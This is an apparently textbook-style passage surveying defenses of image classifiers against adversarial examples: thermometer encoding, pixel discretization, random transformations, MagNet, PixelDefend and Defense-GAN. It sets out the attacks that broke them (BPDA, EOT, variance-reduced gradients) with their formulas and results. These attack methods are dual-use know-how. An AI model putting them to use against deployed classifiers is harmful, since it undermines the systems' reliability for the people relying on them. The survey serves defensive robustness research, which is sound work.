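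Buckman and colleagues also used seven steps of LS-PGA to generate examples for adversarial training, following the method of Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, they reported 50% robust accuracy from the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training. The encoding alone would have matched the best result from ordinary adversarial training at this budget with less computation, and combining the two would have improved on that result by about 30 percentage points.

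In their own black-box test, they crafted adversarial examples on a separate, adversarially trained network without thermometer encoding and fed them to the defended one. Accuracy fell to 67%, compared with 80% under the white-box LS-PGA attack. For at least 13% of the test images, LS-PGA therefore failed although the black-box attack had found an adversarial example within the same budget. Athalye and colleagues took this result as evidence of shattered gradients.

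### Replacing the steps with ramps

Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding with BPDA. The identity function will not do as the stand-in here, because the encoding turns one number into $l$ numbers. They replaced each bit with a clipped ramp:

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1\big)$$

For a pixel at 0.66 and ten levels, the ramps give 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. Rounding every positive value up to 1 recovers the code 1111110000. (The paper prints this step as rounding down, which would give only zeros.)

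Each ramp has a slope of 1 above its threshold and 0 below it. The chain rule then gives an estimated gradient for the pixel:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \approx \sum_{k:\ x > k/l} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau_k}$$

For the pixel at 0.66, the attacker adds up the loss gradients for the first six bits. This estimate is crude because it leaves out the seventh bit, the only one that a small increase could flip. But it gives the attacker a direction for most pixels, which the true derivative does not. The forward pass still uses the real thermometer code.

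Using the ramps in the forward pass as well made the attack many times less effective. The network then received inputs such as 0.56 and 0.46, although it had trained only on ones and zeros, so the attacker was searching for weaknesses in a different system from the one in use. LS-PGA may have a mild form of the same problem, because its early steps feed the network blends of several codes.

Without adversarial training, the BPDA attack reduced accuracy to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, where LS-PGA had left 50%. The encoding alone gave no measurable advantage over a standard network. For the adversarially trained version, Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% accuracy under LS-PGA, then reduced it to 30% with BPDA. Ordinary adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training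 on LS-PGA examples, which taught the network to resist that attack but did not expose it to a stronger one.

*Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) attacked the same network without differentiating the encoding. It trained up to four substitute models and used them to craft the adversarial examples.

### When discretization can work

Thermometer encoding might have been a better defense with a stronger attack during training or with better-placed levels. Both it and colour-depth reduction space their levels evenly, regardless of the images. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested whether levels chosen to suit the data would do better in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*. Their main algorithm finds the most common pixel colour in the training set, adds it to a codebook, discards all pixels within a distance $r$ of it, and repeats until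 the codebook has $k$ entries. The defense then replaces every pixel with the nearest entry.

To attack it, they used BPDA with a smooth average of the codebook entries $c_1, \dots, c_k$ as the stand-in:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{\sum_{t} c_t\, e^{-\alpha\|x-c_t\|}}{\sum_{t} e^{-\alpha\|x-c_t\|}}$$

Entries near $x$ get the most weight, and as $\alpha$ grows the average approaches true rounding. The table shows the results for networks trained on undiscretized images.

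| Dataset, training and budget | Codebook entries | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard, 0.3 | No defense | 99.2 | 0.0 |
| | 2 | 98.8 | 75.4 |
| MNIST, adversarial, 0.3 | No defense | 98.4 | 92.7 |
| | 2 | 98.2 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-10, standard, 2/255 | No defense | 95.0 | 4.2 |
| | 300 | 91.3 | 7.6 |
| | 2 | 24.2 | 15.9 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, 8/255 | No defense | 87.3 | 45.5 |
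| | 300 | 87.3 | 46.9 |

Two entries help a great deal on MNIST, but even 300 make little difference on CIFAR-10. Repeating the adversarial training on discretized images did not change this, and the network with 300 entries reached 46.6%. Eight evenly spaced levels per colour channel gave 46.9% after the same retraining, so careful placement gained nothing on CIFAR-10. These experiments did not use thermometer codes, but they suggest that a stronger training attack would at best have helped Buckman and colleagues' network match ordinary adversarial training.

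Chen and colleagues explain the difference by how well the pixel values separate into clusters. Suppose a pixel lies at distance $d_1$ from its nearest codebook entry and $d_2$ from the next nearest. An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can increase the first distance by at most $\epsilon$ and reduce the second by at most $\epsilon$. If

$$d_2 - d_1 > 2\epsilon$$

the pixel keeps its entry under every allowed attack. With entries at 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.1, only pixels between 0.4 and 0.6 can switch, and MNIST images contain few of those.

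This makes it possible to prove robustness for individual images. If $m$ pixels can switch between two entries, the attacker can produce at most $2^m$ different images after discretization. When $m is small enough, a computer can check the classifier's answer on all of them, and if every answer is correct, no attack within the budget can succeed. At a budget of 0.1, Chen and colleagues certified 96.43% of the MNIST test images this way, compared with 94.18% for the best earlier method, which was far more complicated. The certified share fell to 69.0% at 0.15 and 4.3% at 0.3. At 0.3, nearly all the remaining images had too many combinations to check, so the low figure is weak evidence about whether attacks on them would succeed.

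They also proved a more general result for an idealized dataset whose pixels cluster tightly around a few true colours. If these colours are more than $16\nu$ apart, and the classifier tolerates a shift of up to $\nu$ in each colour, then with high probability discretization extends its tolerance to attacks of up to $5\nu$. Purely binary data is the limiting case and doesn't require clusters. *Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) applies this to classifiers with binary inputs. Rounding undoes any change smaller than 0.5, so accuracy under attacks with a budget of 0.3 was exactly the clean accuracy. The experiments used only FGSM, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the attack.

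CIFAR-10 colours do not form separate clusters, so a defender can either choose a few widely spaced entries and lose detail that the classifier needs, or choose many closely spaced ones and let the attacker switch pixels between them. For the median MNIST image, Chen and colleagues found that an attacker could switch about 47 of the 784 pixels, which allows roughly $2^{47}$ discretized pictures. For the median CIFAR-10 image with 300 entries, there were about $300^{276}$ possible pictures. For almost any picture, a standard classifier gets some very similar picture wrong, so at least one of these discretized pictures is very likely to fool it. Chen and colleagues apply the same argument to thermometer encoding because it also rounds each value to one of a fixed number of levels.

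The argument for CIFAR-10 is a heuristic, unlike the MNIST certificate, and it depends on the classifier being fragile. Retraining makes the classifier less fragile. A network retrained without adversarial examples on pictures with two levels per colour channel kept 46.4% accuracy at 2/255, compared with 4.2% for the undefended network. However, its clean accuracy was only 80.4%, and the adversarially trained network in the table kept 45.5% under perturbations four times as large.

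### Later attempts at discretization

Several later papers also discretized the input. *Spartan Networks* (2018) let the network learn the thresholds, and *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) discretized the network's parameters as well. In reinforcement learning, where the input is an agent's observation of its surroundings, *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) found the trade-off that Chen and colleagues had described. Smaller codebooks resisted attacks better, and as the codebooks grew, the networks behaved more like undefended ones.

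A recent version uses dithering, an old printing technique that rounds each pixel and spreads the rounding error over its neighbours to preserve average brightness. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) used it to reduce each colour channel to three levels, then blurred the result and passed it to DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. The attack, at 3/255, averaged gradients over randomly transformed copies of the picture so that the perturbation would survive preprocessing. Without a defense, it reduced accuracy on a set of everyday photographs from 94.9% to 0.4%. Accuracy under attack was 69.7% with blur alone and 79.6% with dithering and blur, so dithering added only about ten points.

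Belousov and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which quantized the image during the search and treated rounding as the identity when computing gradients. The lowest accuracy it reached was 77.3%, and they concluded that the defense holds up, but their detailed results make this doubtful. The attack reached 77.3% when it quantized at only half of the steps, on average. When it quantized at every step, with the same three levels as the defense, accuracy rose to 89.9%, almost the clean accuracy of 90.8%, even though modelling a defense more closely should make an attack stronger. They suggest that constant quantization constrains the gradients too much, which would mean that the search was failing. The attack as they describe it also takes no gradient through the blur, although blurring is linear and has an exact derivative. The 77.3% is therefore a loose upper bound on the defense's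 accuracy under attack.

Even with a sound gradient approximation, the details of the search affect an attack's strength. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) attacked networks that convert images into sequences of codebook entries. It compared several losses that gave the same gradient information and differed only in whether they measured the change before or after rounding to the codebook. Measuring it before rounding gave the strongest attack in nearly all cases, because the attack uses the loss value to decide which candidate to keep.

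Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, made the rounding random. Spiking networks process an image over several time steps, and at each step this encoding rounds every pixel up or down with probabilities that preserve its average value. With levels at 0, 0.5 and 1, a value of 0.66 becomes 1 with probability 0.32 and 0.5 with probability 0.68. The rounding also preserves the adversarial perturbation on average, so any protection must come from the noise or from how the network responds to it.

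On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the encoding raised one network's accuracy under 50-step PGD from 0% to 6.4% and lowered its clean accuracy from 90.9% to 87.4%. With adversarial training, accuracy under the same attack rose from 14.1% to 20.8%. Even these gains may be overstated. Liu and colleagues also used APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adjusts its step size by comparing losses. Against the adversarially trained network without random rounding, ten steps of APGD left 14.6% accuracy, compared with 17.2% for ten steps of PGD. With random rounding, APGD was the weaker attack, leaving 34.4% compared with 24.9% for PGD. Fresh random draws make APGD's loss comparisons unreliable, and none of the attacks in these results used EOT.

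## Randomized transformations: resizing, total variation minimization and image quilting

Unlike rounding, which changes a given picture the same way every time, a random preprocessor changes it differently on each run. Two papers from November 2017 tested random preprocessors on ImageNet. Guo and colleagues cropped pictures, dropped pixels and rebuilt pictures from patches, while Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, only resized and padded them. Both defenses did well in their designers' tests, but the following year attackers reduced the accuracy of both to 0%.

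### Cropping, dropping pixels and quilting

The simplest random transformation in Guo and colleagues' study is cropping and rescaling. The defender cuts 30 random 90 × 90 pixel squares from a 224 × 224 pixel image, enlarges each to full size, and averages the classifier's predictions. This moves and stretches the perturbation, which the attacker had fitted to particular pixel positions.

Total variation minimization drops each pixel value with probability 0.5, then looks for a smooth picture that agrees with the remaining values. If the mask $M$ is 1 for kept values and 0 for dropped ones, the new picture $z$ solves

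$$\min_z \; \|M \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(z)$$

$$\mathrm{TV}(z) = \sum_k \Big[\sum_i \|z(i,:,k) - z(i-1,:,k)\|_2 + \sum_j \|z(:,j,k) - z(:,j-1,k)\|_2\Big]$$

where $i$ runs over rows, $j$ over columns and $k$ over the three colour channels. The first term keeps $z$ close to the surviving values. The second, the total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring rows and columns, so minimizing it smooths out speckle. Guo and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.03. (Their printed formula has the mask the wrong way round and would fit the picture to the dropped values. With half the values dropped at random, the two versions behave alike.)

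Image quilting rebuilds the input image from patches of clean photographs. The defender first collects a million 5-by-5-pixel patches from clean training photographs. For each position in the input image, the defense finds the ten most similar patches in this bank, picks one at random, and joins overlapping patches along the least visible seams. The result contains none of the original pixels, and Guo and colleagues thought the bank was unlikely to contain the structures found in adversarial images.

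Quilting distorts images a good deal, so they retrained a ResNet-50 on transformed images. The table shows its accuracy under grey-box attacks that targeted the retrained network, with perturbations whose Euclidean length was about 6% of the image's. The last column shows the accuracy of a larger network that other researchers had trained on FGSM examples from several models.

| Accuracy (%) | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
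|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 80.3 |
| FGSM | 49.5 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 69.2 |
| Iterative FGSM | 43.9 | 41.0 | 33.2 | 5.1 |
| DeepFool | 44.9 | 44.7 | 34.5 | 1.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.1 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 22.2 |

With the strongest transformations, the classifier's first choice was right for more than 60% of images (top-1 accuracy) when the perturbation's norm was only 1% of the image's norm.

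Even in these grey-box results, accuracy depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Under iterative FGSM, the quilting network was about 66% accurate on adversarial images made to fool an ordinary ResNet-50. Its accuracy fell to 33% when the images were made to fool the quilting network itself, even though the attacker still knew nothing about the quilting.

Guo and colleagues concluded that randomness was "particularly crucial" for a strong defense. They argued that an attacker must find one perturbation that changes the prediction for the whole distribution of possible images, which is harder than fooling the classifier on a single image. They also expected the solver in total variation minimization and the discrete patch choice in quilting to block gradients, but they left attacks designed for these transformations to future work.

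### Resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues' defense needs no retraining and almost no computation. It enlarges a picture of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size $r$ between 299 and 330, then places it at a random position on a black square of 331 by 331. A picture of size $r$ fits in $332 - r$ positions horizontally and as many vertically, so the number of different patterns is

$$\sum_{r=299}^{330} (332 - r)^2 = 33^2 + 32^2 + \dots + 2^2 = 12{,}528$$

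The test images were ImageNet pictures that all the tested networks classified correctly, so accuracy without the defense or an attack was 100%. Without an attack, the randomization lowered accuracy only to between 97.3% and 99.3%, depending on the network.

The strongest possible attacker would consider all the patterns, but Xie and colleagues called this "computationally impossible" and doubted that such an attack would converge. Their strongest attacker instead used 21 fixed patterns. Four of the five picture sizes were placed at each corner and in the centre, while the largest had only one possible position. The table gives the results for the network Inception-v3.

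| Accuracy (%) | Attacker ignores randomization | 21 patterns, tested on the same 21 | 21 patterns, tested on random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 10/255 | 52.4 | 30.4 | 32.8 |
| DeepFool | 98.3 | 0.6 | 81.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9 | 0.6 | 62.9 |

The iterative attacks almost always succeeded on the 21 patterns they had used and usually failed on others. Xie and colleagues took this as evidence that adversarial examples rarely transfer between patterns. However, in the SHIELD tests, even JPEG at quality 100 undid most DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner perturbations. The one-step attack lowered accuracy the most, to 32.8%, which is a symptom of obfuscated gradients.

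Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defense came second among 107 entries in the contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). The combination scored 0.924 against 156 attacks, compared with 0.773 for the adversarially trained network alone.

### A few random draws are enough

An attacker using EOT needs only a few of the 12,528 patterns at each step, drawn afresh each time. The error of the averaged gradient depends on how much the gradients differ between patterns and on how many the attacker draws. The total number of patterns has little effect, just as an opinion poll needs about as many respondents in a small country as in a large one. Many patterns also produce nearly the same picture, shifted by a pixel or two. The attack with 21 patterns failed because the patterns were fixed and the perturbation could overfit to them. Drawing new patterns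 at each step avoids this.

With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' defense to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031. The original figure was 32.8%, at a slightly larger budget of 10/255. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random runs, but they could still make it output any wrong class they chose for 100% of the pictures.

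They also broke each of Guo and colleagues' transformations. Cropping is differentiable, so EOT was enough. For total variation minimization and quilting, they combined EOT with BPDA. Their attacks reduced the strongest defense's accuracy to 0%, and had a 100% success rate at producing a chosen wrong class, at the 1% perturbation size where Guo and colleagues had reported over 60% accuracy.

Quilting replaces all of the attacker's pixels with clean patches, but the attacker can still influence which patches the defense picks. It works like the codebooks in the previous section, with patches as the entries. If the attacker brightens a region, the most similar patches in the bank are brighter too, and the chosen patches can still form an adversarial image together. Athalye and colleagues allow that quilting may be stronger if the attacker doesn't fully know the exact process, though this again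 relies on secrecy.

Attackers may not need to average over several draws at each step. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated these attacks with a single draw per step. The original attack on Xie and colleagues' defense had used 1,000 steps with 30 draws each, for 30,000 gradients. Gao and colleagues reached 100% success with 200 steps and 200 gradients. Against Guo and colleagues' random cropping, 1,000 steps with one draw each succeeded 99.0% of the time. Successive steps use different draws, so the attack still averages over the randomness across steps. The attack that Xie and colleagues thought impossible therefore needs fewer gradients per step than the 21-pattern attack they ran.

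Averaging does help against stronger randomness. Gao and colleagues tested a defense that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. Using 1,000 gradients in total, a targeted attack succeeded 40.3% of the time when it took 100 steps and averaged ten gradients at each, and 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one gradient each. Results like this suggest that a defender could benefit from adding more randomness.

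### Barrage of Random Transforms

*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) introduces BaRT, a defense that combines many individually weak transformations, including JPEG compression, swirls, noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising. For each picture, BaRT picks several at random and applies them in random order with random strengths. Picking 10 out of 25 transformations allows $25!/15!$ sequences, about 12 trillion, without counting the different strengths (formula from the textbook by Mucsányi and colleagues).

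NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* reports that each transformation failed completely when used alone. With ten per picture, top-1 accuracy on ImageNet under attack was 36%, compared with 1.5% for an adversarially trained network, which is the 24-fold improvement cited in the abstract. Clean accuracy fell from 76% to 65%. The attacks used both EOT and BPDA, with small neural networks trained to imitate the transformations, and took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's multi-GPU servers.

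The NVIDIA article counts the attack's computing time in the defense's favour, by analogy with cryptography. Athalye and colleagues had already rejected this argument in their 2018 paper. They wrote that if two defenses are otherwise equally robust, one is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. A tenfold or even thousandfold slowdown is tiny by the standards of cryptography, and a better attack can remove it.

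Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) found such an attack in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. BaRT's code was not public, so they rebuilt the defense and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at a budget of 16/255. All the attacks in the table used EOT and 40 steps, and differed only in how they computed the gradient through the transformations.

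| Accuracy (%) | No attack | Imitation networks | Identity | Exact gradient where one exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all BaRT transformations | 88.1 | 52.3 | 36.5 | 25.2 |
| Differentiable transformations only | 87.4 | 65.3 | 41.3 | 26.1 |

The imitation networks that Raff and colleagues had used were the weakest option, worse than ignoring the transformations in the backward pass. One reason is that each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, while a random crop can move content much further across a 224-by-224 image. The networks had also been trained only on unmodified images, but during the attack they received images that earlier transformations had altered. One bad approximation in a chain of ten can spoil the whole gradient. Räber and colleagues found the opposite ranking for neural codecs, where a trained surrogate worked better than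 treating the codec as the identity in the backward pass, so an evaluator has to try both.

### The variance of the gradient

Exact gradients alone did not make attacks on these defenses reliable. Sitawarin and colleagues next built the strongest defense they could from differentiable versions of 33 transformations, using an automatic search to tune their strengths and probabilities. Ordinary PGD with EOT reduced its accuracy on Imagenette from 89.0% to 70.8%, which made the defense seem robust, but their own attack reduced accuracy to 6.3%.

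The difference came from the variance of the gradient, meaning how much it changes from one set of draws to the next. For a smooth and convex problem, the error of stochastic gradient methods after $T$ steps is of order

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the gradient. An attack on a network is not convex, but in these experiments the attacks with less noise were also the stronger ones. Standard EOT computes the loss for each draw and averages the losses. Sitawarin and colleagues first averaged the classifier's raw class scores over the draws, and then maximized the margin

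$$\max_{j \neq y} \bar{f}_j - \bar{f}_y, \qquad \bar{f} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(g_{r_i}(x))$$

between the best wrong class and the correct one. They also kept the order of transformations the same for all draws within a step. This makes the gradient slightly biased but less noisy, and by itself it lowered accuracy under ordinary EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%. Another change gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections. Finally, they added momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps and so averages out noise over time. Without momentum, the rest of the attack left 51% accuracy.

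In 200-step attacks, adding draws did not strengthen ordinary EOT, which left 74.8% accuracy with 5 draws per step and 76.1% with 20. An evaluator could have taken this as a sign that the attack had converged. AutoAttack was even weaker, leaving 85.5% accuracy in its standard version with ten draws per step and 88.6% in its version for random defenses. It tends to stop as soon as an image is misclassified once, and the next random draw often reverses the error. In slides on the work, Sitawarin and colleagues recommend at least a few thousand steps against this kind of defense.

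On CIFAR-10, the tuned defense kept 29.9% accuracy at 8/255. Adversarial training with a 50-step version of the new attack raised this to 41.3%, still below the 45.3% reached by adversarial training without random transformations. On Imagenette, adversarial training raised the defense's accuracy only to 8.7%, compared with 37.1% for an adversarially trained network without the transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues think 50 steps were too few to find strong training examples, so a better result may be possible with much more compute.

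They did not run the full attack on the version with non-differentiable transformations, so the 25.2% reached after only 40 steps is an upper bound for that version. Four months after these results, *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) still described BaRT as one of the few defenses to withstand attacks tailored to it.

### Robustness and invariance

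Gao and colleagues offer a general reason why these defenses fail. Random transformations confuse the classifier as well as the attacker, so designers usually train the classifier on transformed pictures until it copes with them. If it learns to do this perfectly, it gives the same answer with or without the transformation:

$$F(g_r(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for every draw } r \text{ and every input } x$$

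The classifier is then invariant to the randomness, so any adversarial example for the undefended classifier $F$ also works against the defended system.

They prove the trade-off for a simple case. Inputs are single numbers from two classes, normally distributed around $-1$ and $+1$ with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier looks only at the sign. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean of 1 represents the way transformations push pictures away from what the classifier has learned. For $\sigma = 1$ and a budget of 0.5, their formulas give these percentages:

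| | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |
| Random shift, original classifier | 71.1 | 60.9 | 85.7 |
| Random shift, retrained classifier | 76.0 | 63.8 | 83.9 |
| Retrained, majority vote over many draws | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which rises when the defense first lowers the classifier's accuracy and falls back as retraining and voting restore it. But in the middle column, which counts all inputs, the random shift lowers accuracy under attack until the vote cancels its effect. The last column rises because the defended classifier already gets many borderline inputs wrong without an attack, leaving fewer for the attacker to flip.

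Gao and colleagues found the same pattern on Imagenette at 8/255, where they applied up to six BaRT transformations and took a majority vote over 500 draws. Training on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of 0.3 or more, a targeted attack almost always failed before this training and succeeded far more often after it.

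The trade-off fits the earlier defenses too. Guo and colleagues found that retraining on transformed images greatly improved their results, but the attackers in those tests did not know about the transformations. Against an attacker who does, the same retraining weakens the defense. Xie and colleagues did not need to retrain because their networks already tolerated resizing and padding with almost no loss of accuracy. They presented their 97% to 99% clean accuracy as an advantage, but it was also a sign that the randomization changed little.

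Randomness can still slow down an attacker with a limited number of queries, because each answer is noisy. In their companion article, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), Gao and colleagues accept this benefit but report no evidence that random preprocessing works in the white-box setting, except for randomized smoothing, which uses noise to prove robustness. Research on the black-box use continues, for example in *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2025). For white-box attacks, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Decoupled Visual Representation Masking* (2024) lists an effective defense against EOT as a problem for future research.

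The invariance condition covers every input, including adversarial ones, but high clean accuracy only requires that preprocessing not change the classifier's answer on clean pictures. The argument therefore still allows a preprocessor that could leave the answer unchanged for clean pictures and correct it for adversarial ones. Resizing, cropping and noise cannot do this reliably, because they treat both kinds of picture alike. A preprocessor would need some knowledge of what natural pictures look like, which is what generative models learn.

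## MagNet, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN: projecting inputs onto learned image distributions

Almost every possible grid of pixel values looks like static. Many researchers suppose that pictures of things like digits or dogs lie on or near a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all grids. A handwritten 4 can vary in slant, width and thickness, but most changes to its 784 pixels produce something nobody would write. According to the manifold hypothesis, adversarial examples lie off this surface, where the classifier had no training images to learn from. If so, a defender can remove an attack by moving the input to the nearest point on the surface. Clean pictures should hardly change, because they are already on or near it.

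*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) built a defense on the idea that adversarial images lie outside the distribution of natural images. Its formal definition partly assumes this, because it counts an image as adversarial only if it does not occur naturally. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea by training PixelCNN, a generative model that assigns a probability to every image, on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. Attacks that changed each colour value by at most 8 of 256 levels made the pictures systematically less probable, although PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier. Random noise of the same size also made pictures less probable, but the classifier still labelled 87% of the noisy pictures correctly, compared with 92% of the clean ones. Leaving the distribution is therefore not enough to cause an error.

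### MagNet: autoencoders that reject or reform

MagNet uses autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input. An autoencoder that has seen only clean images copies similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its reconstruction error

$$E(x) = \|x - ae(x)\|_p$$

gives a rough estimate of the distance from $x$ to the manifold. A detector rejects the input if this error exceeds a threshold, which Meng and Chen set so that each detector rejected at most 0.1% of clean validation images on MNIST and 0.5% on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10 they added detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for $x$ and $ae(x)$, much as feature squeezing does. If no detector objects, a reformer passes $ae(x)$ to the classifier in place of $x$. The detectors are meant to catch large perturbations, and the reformer to repair small ones.

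Against attacks designed to fool the classifier alone, MagNet scored above 99% on MNIST for nine of ten attacks, and between 76% and 100% on CIFAR-10. These figures count a rejected adversarial image as a success, so they can exceed the accuracy on clean images, which MagNet lowered from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. When Meng and Chen attacked the classifier and reformer together, accuracy dropped to zero. They considered white-box security unachievable for the time being and proposed keeping the autoencoder's weights secret. In their test, the defense picked one of eight autoencoders at random for each input, and accuracy was about 81% when the attacker had optimized against one of the eight. This was mostly because the attacker had usually targeted the wrong autoencoder. Accuracy was almost zero when the attack targeted the autoencoder in use and about 92.5% otherwise, and seven eighths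 of 92.5% is 81%.

An attacker can do better by optimizing against many autoencoders at once. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders of their own, none of them among the 16 that the defender used, and minimized

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x')\big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second is low when the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen class after each reformer $R_j$, and the third is zero when every detector score $D_j$ is below its threshold $\tau_j$. To leave a safety margin for the defender's unknown detectors, they made their own ten times as strict, rejecting 1% of clean images. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, without access to the defender's weights. The average $\ell_2$ distortion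 was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for the undefended networks.

MagNet can fail even against an attacker who is unaware of it, the kind it was best suited to resist. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, crafted examples on an undefended network while keeping the sum of the absolute pixel changes small. These examples bypassed MagNet on both datasets, which showed that the earlier results had depended on which distance the attacker minimized.

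Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a network trained to turn adversarial images into clean ones in a single pass. An ordinary attack on APE-GAN and the classifier together always succeeded. On average, APE-GAN's outputs were about a third further from the originals than the attacked images were, so the attack caused APE-GAN to add to the distortion.

### PixelDefend: searching for a more probable image

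An autoencoder gives no explicit control over how far it moves an image. PixelDefend sets a limit and looks for the most probable image within it:

$$\max_{X^*} \; p(X^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|X^* - X\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{defend}}$$

PixelCNN supplies the probability by predicting each colour value from the ones before it, row by row, so that $p(X) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$. Finding the exact maximum is intractable, and a standard gradient-based optimizer usually made the image less probable, so Song and colleagues used a greedy search. It goes through the colour values in order, computes PixelCNN's probabilities for all 256 levels given the values already cleaned, and picks the most probable level within $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ of the input value. On CIFAR-10 they allowed a change of up to 16 levels, so a value of 100 could become anything from 84 to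 116. The range must be wide enough to remove the perturbation, but far too wide a range would turn every picture into the same most probable image.

Under the strongest attack tested, with a perturbation budget of 8 levels, PixelDefend raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 0% to 46%. With a classifier trained on FGSM examples, PixelDefend reached 69%. These attacks used the classifier's weights but did not account for the purifier.

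Song and colleagues gave three reasons to expect that the whole system would be difficult to attack. First, when they unrolled the search into one very deep network, its gradients vanished, and the attack returned 100 images unchanged after about ten hours of computation. Second, the probability was hard to optimize by gradient descent. Third, PixelCNN and the classifier had been trained separately, so a change that made an image more probable was unlikely to also fool the classifier.

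The third reason depends on the attacker having to make the image more probable, but the purifier does that anyway. The attacker only needs an input whose purified version the classifier gets wrong, and the attacker's changes often carry through to the purified image. Suppose the most probable level for some pixel under PixelCNN is 130, and levels become less probable with distance from it. An input of 100 becomes 116, the highest level allowed. If the attacker raises the input by 8, to 108, the output also rises by 8, to 124. If the most probable level is 105 instead, both inputs become 105 and the attacker's change has no effect on that pixel, though changes to earlier pixels may still shift which level is most probable.

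Athalye and colleagues avoided the vanishing gradients with BPDA, replacing PixelDefend's search with the identity function when computing gradients. At a budget of 0.031, or 8 pixel levels, accuracy fell to 9%. Combining PixelDefend with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues gave no more robustness than the adversarial training alone. In place of the original PixelCNN, they used PixelCNN++, a later version for which a trained model was available.

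### Defense-GAN: searching for a latent code

*Defense-GAN* represents the manifold more directly, as the set of all images that a generator can produce. The generator $G$ comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to make images that a second cannot tell from real ones. It takes a short vector $z$, called a latent code, and outputs an image $G(z)$. To clean an input $x$, the defense solves

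$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

and gives $G(z^*)$ to the classifier. It approximates the minimum with $L$ steps of gradient descent from each of $R$ random starting codes, and keeps the closest image found. The standard setting was 200 steps and ten starts. If the GAN had learned the data perfectly and the search always found the true minimum, clean images would pass through unchanged.

The search often gets stuck. With 100 steps from a single start, clean accuracy on MNIST was 70.4%, compared with 99.7% from 20 starts. Taking more steps also had a drawback in tests with ten starts against FGSM attacks, which were computed on a substitute network with a budget of 0.3.

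| MNIST accuracy (%) | 25 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps | 1,600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.7 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| FGSM | 79.6 | 89.5 | 93.3 | 90.8 |

*Defense-GAN* attributes the decline after 400 steps to the search reproducing part of the adversarial noise. A more thorough search matches the attacked input more closely, including the noise that the defender is trying to remove.

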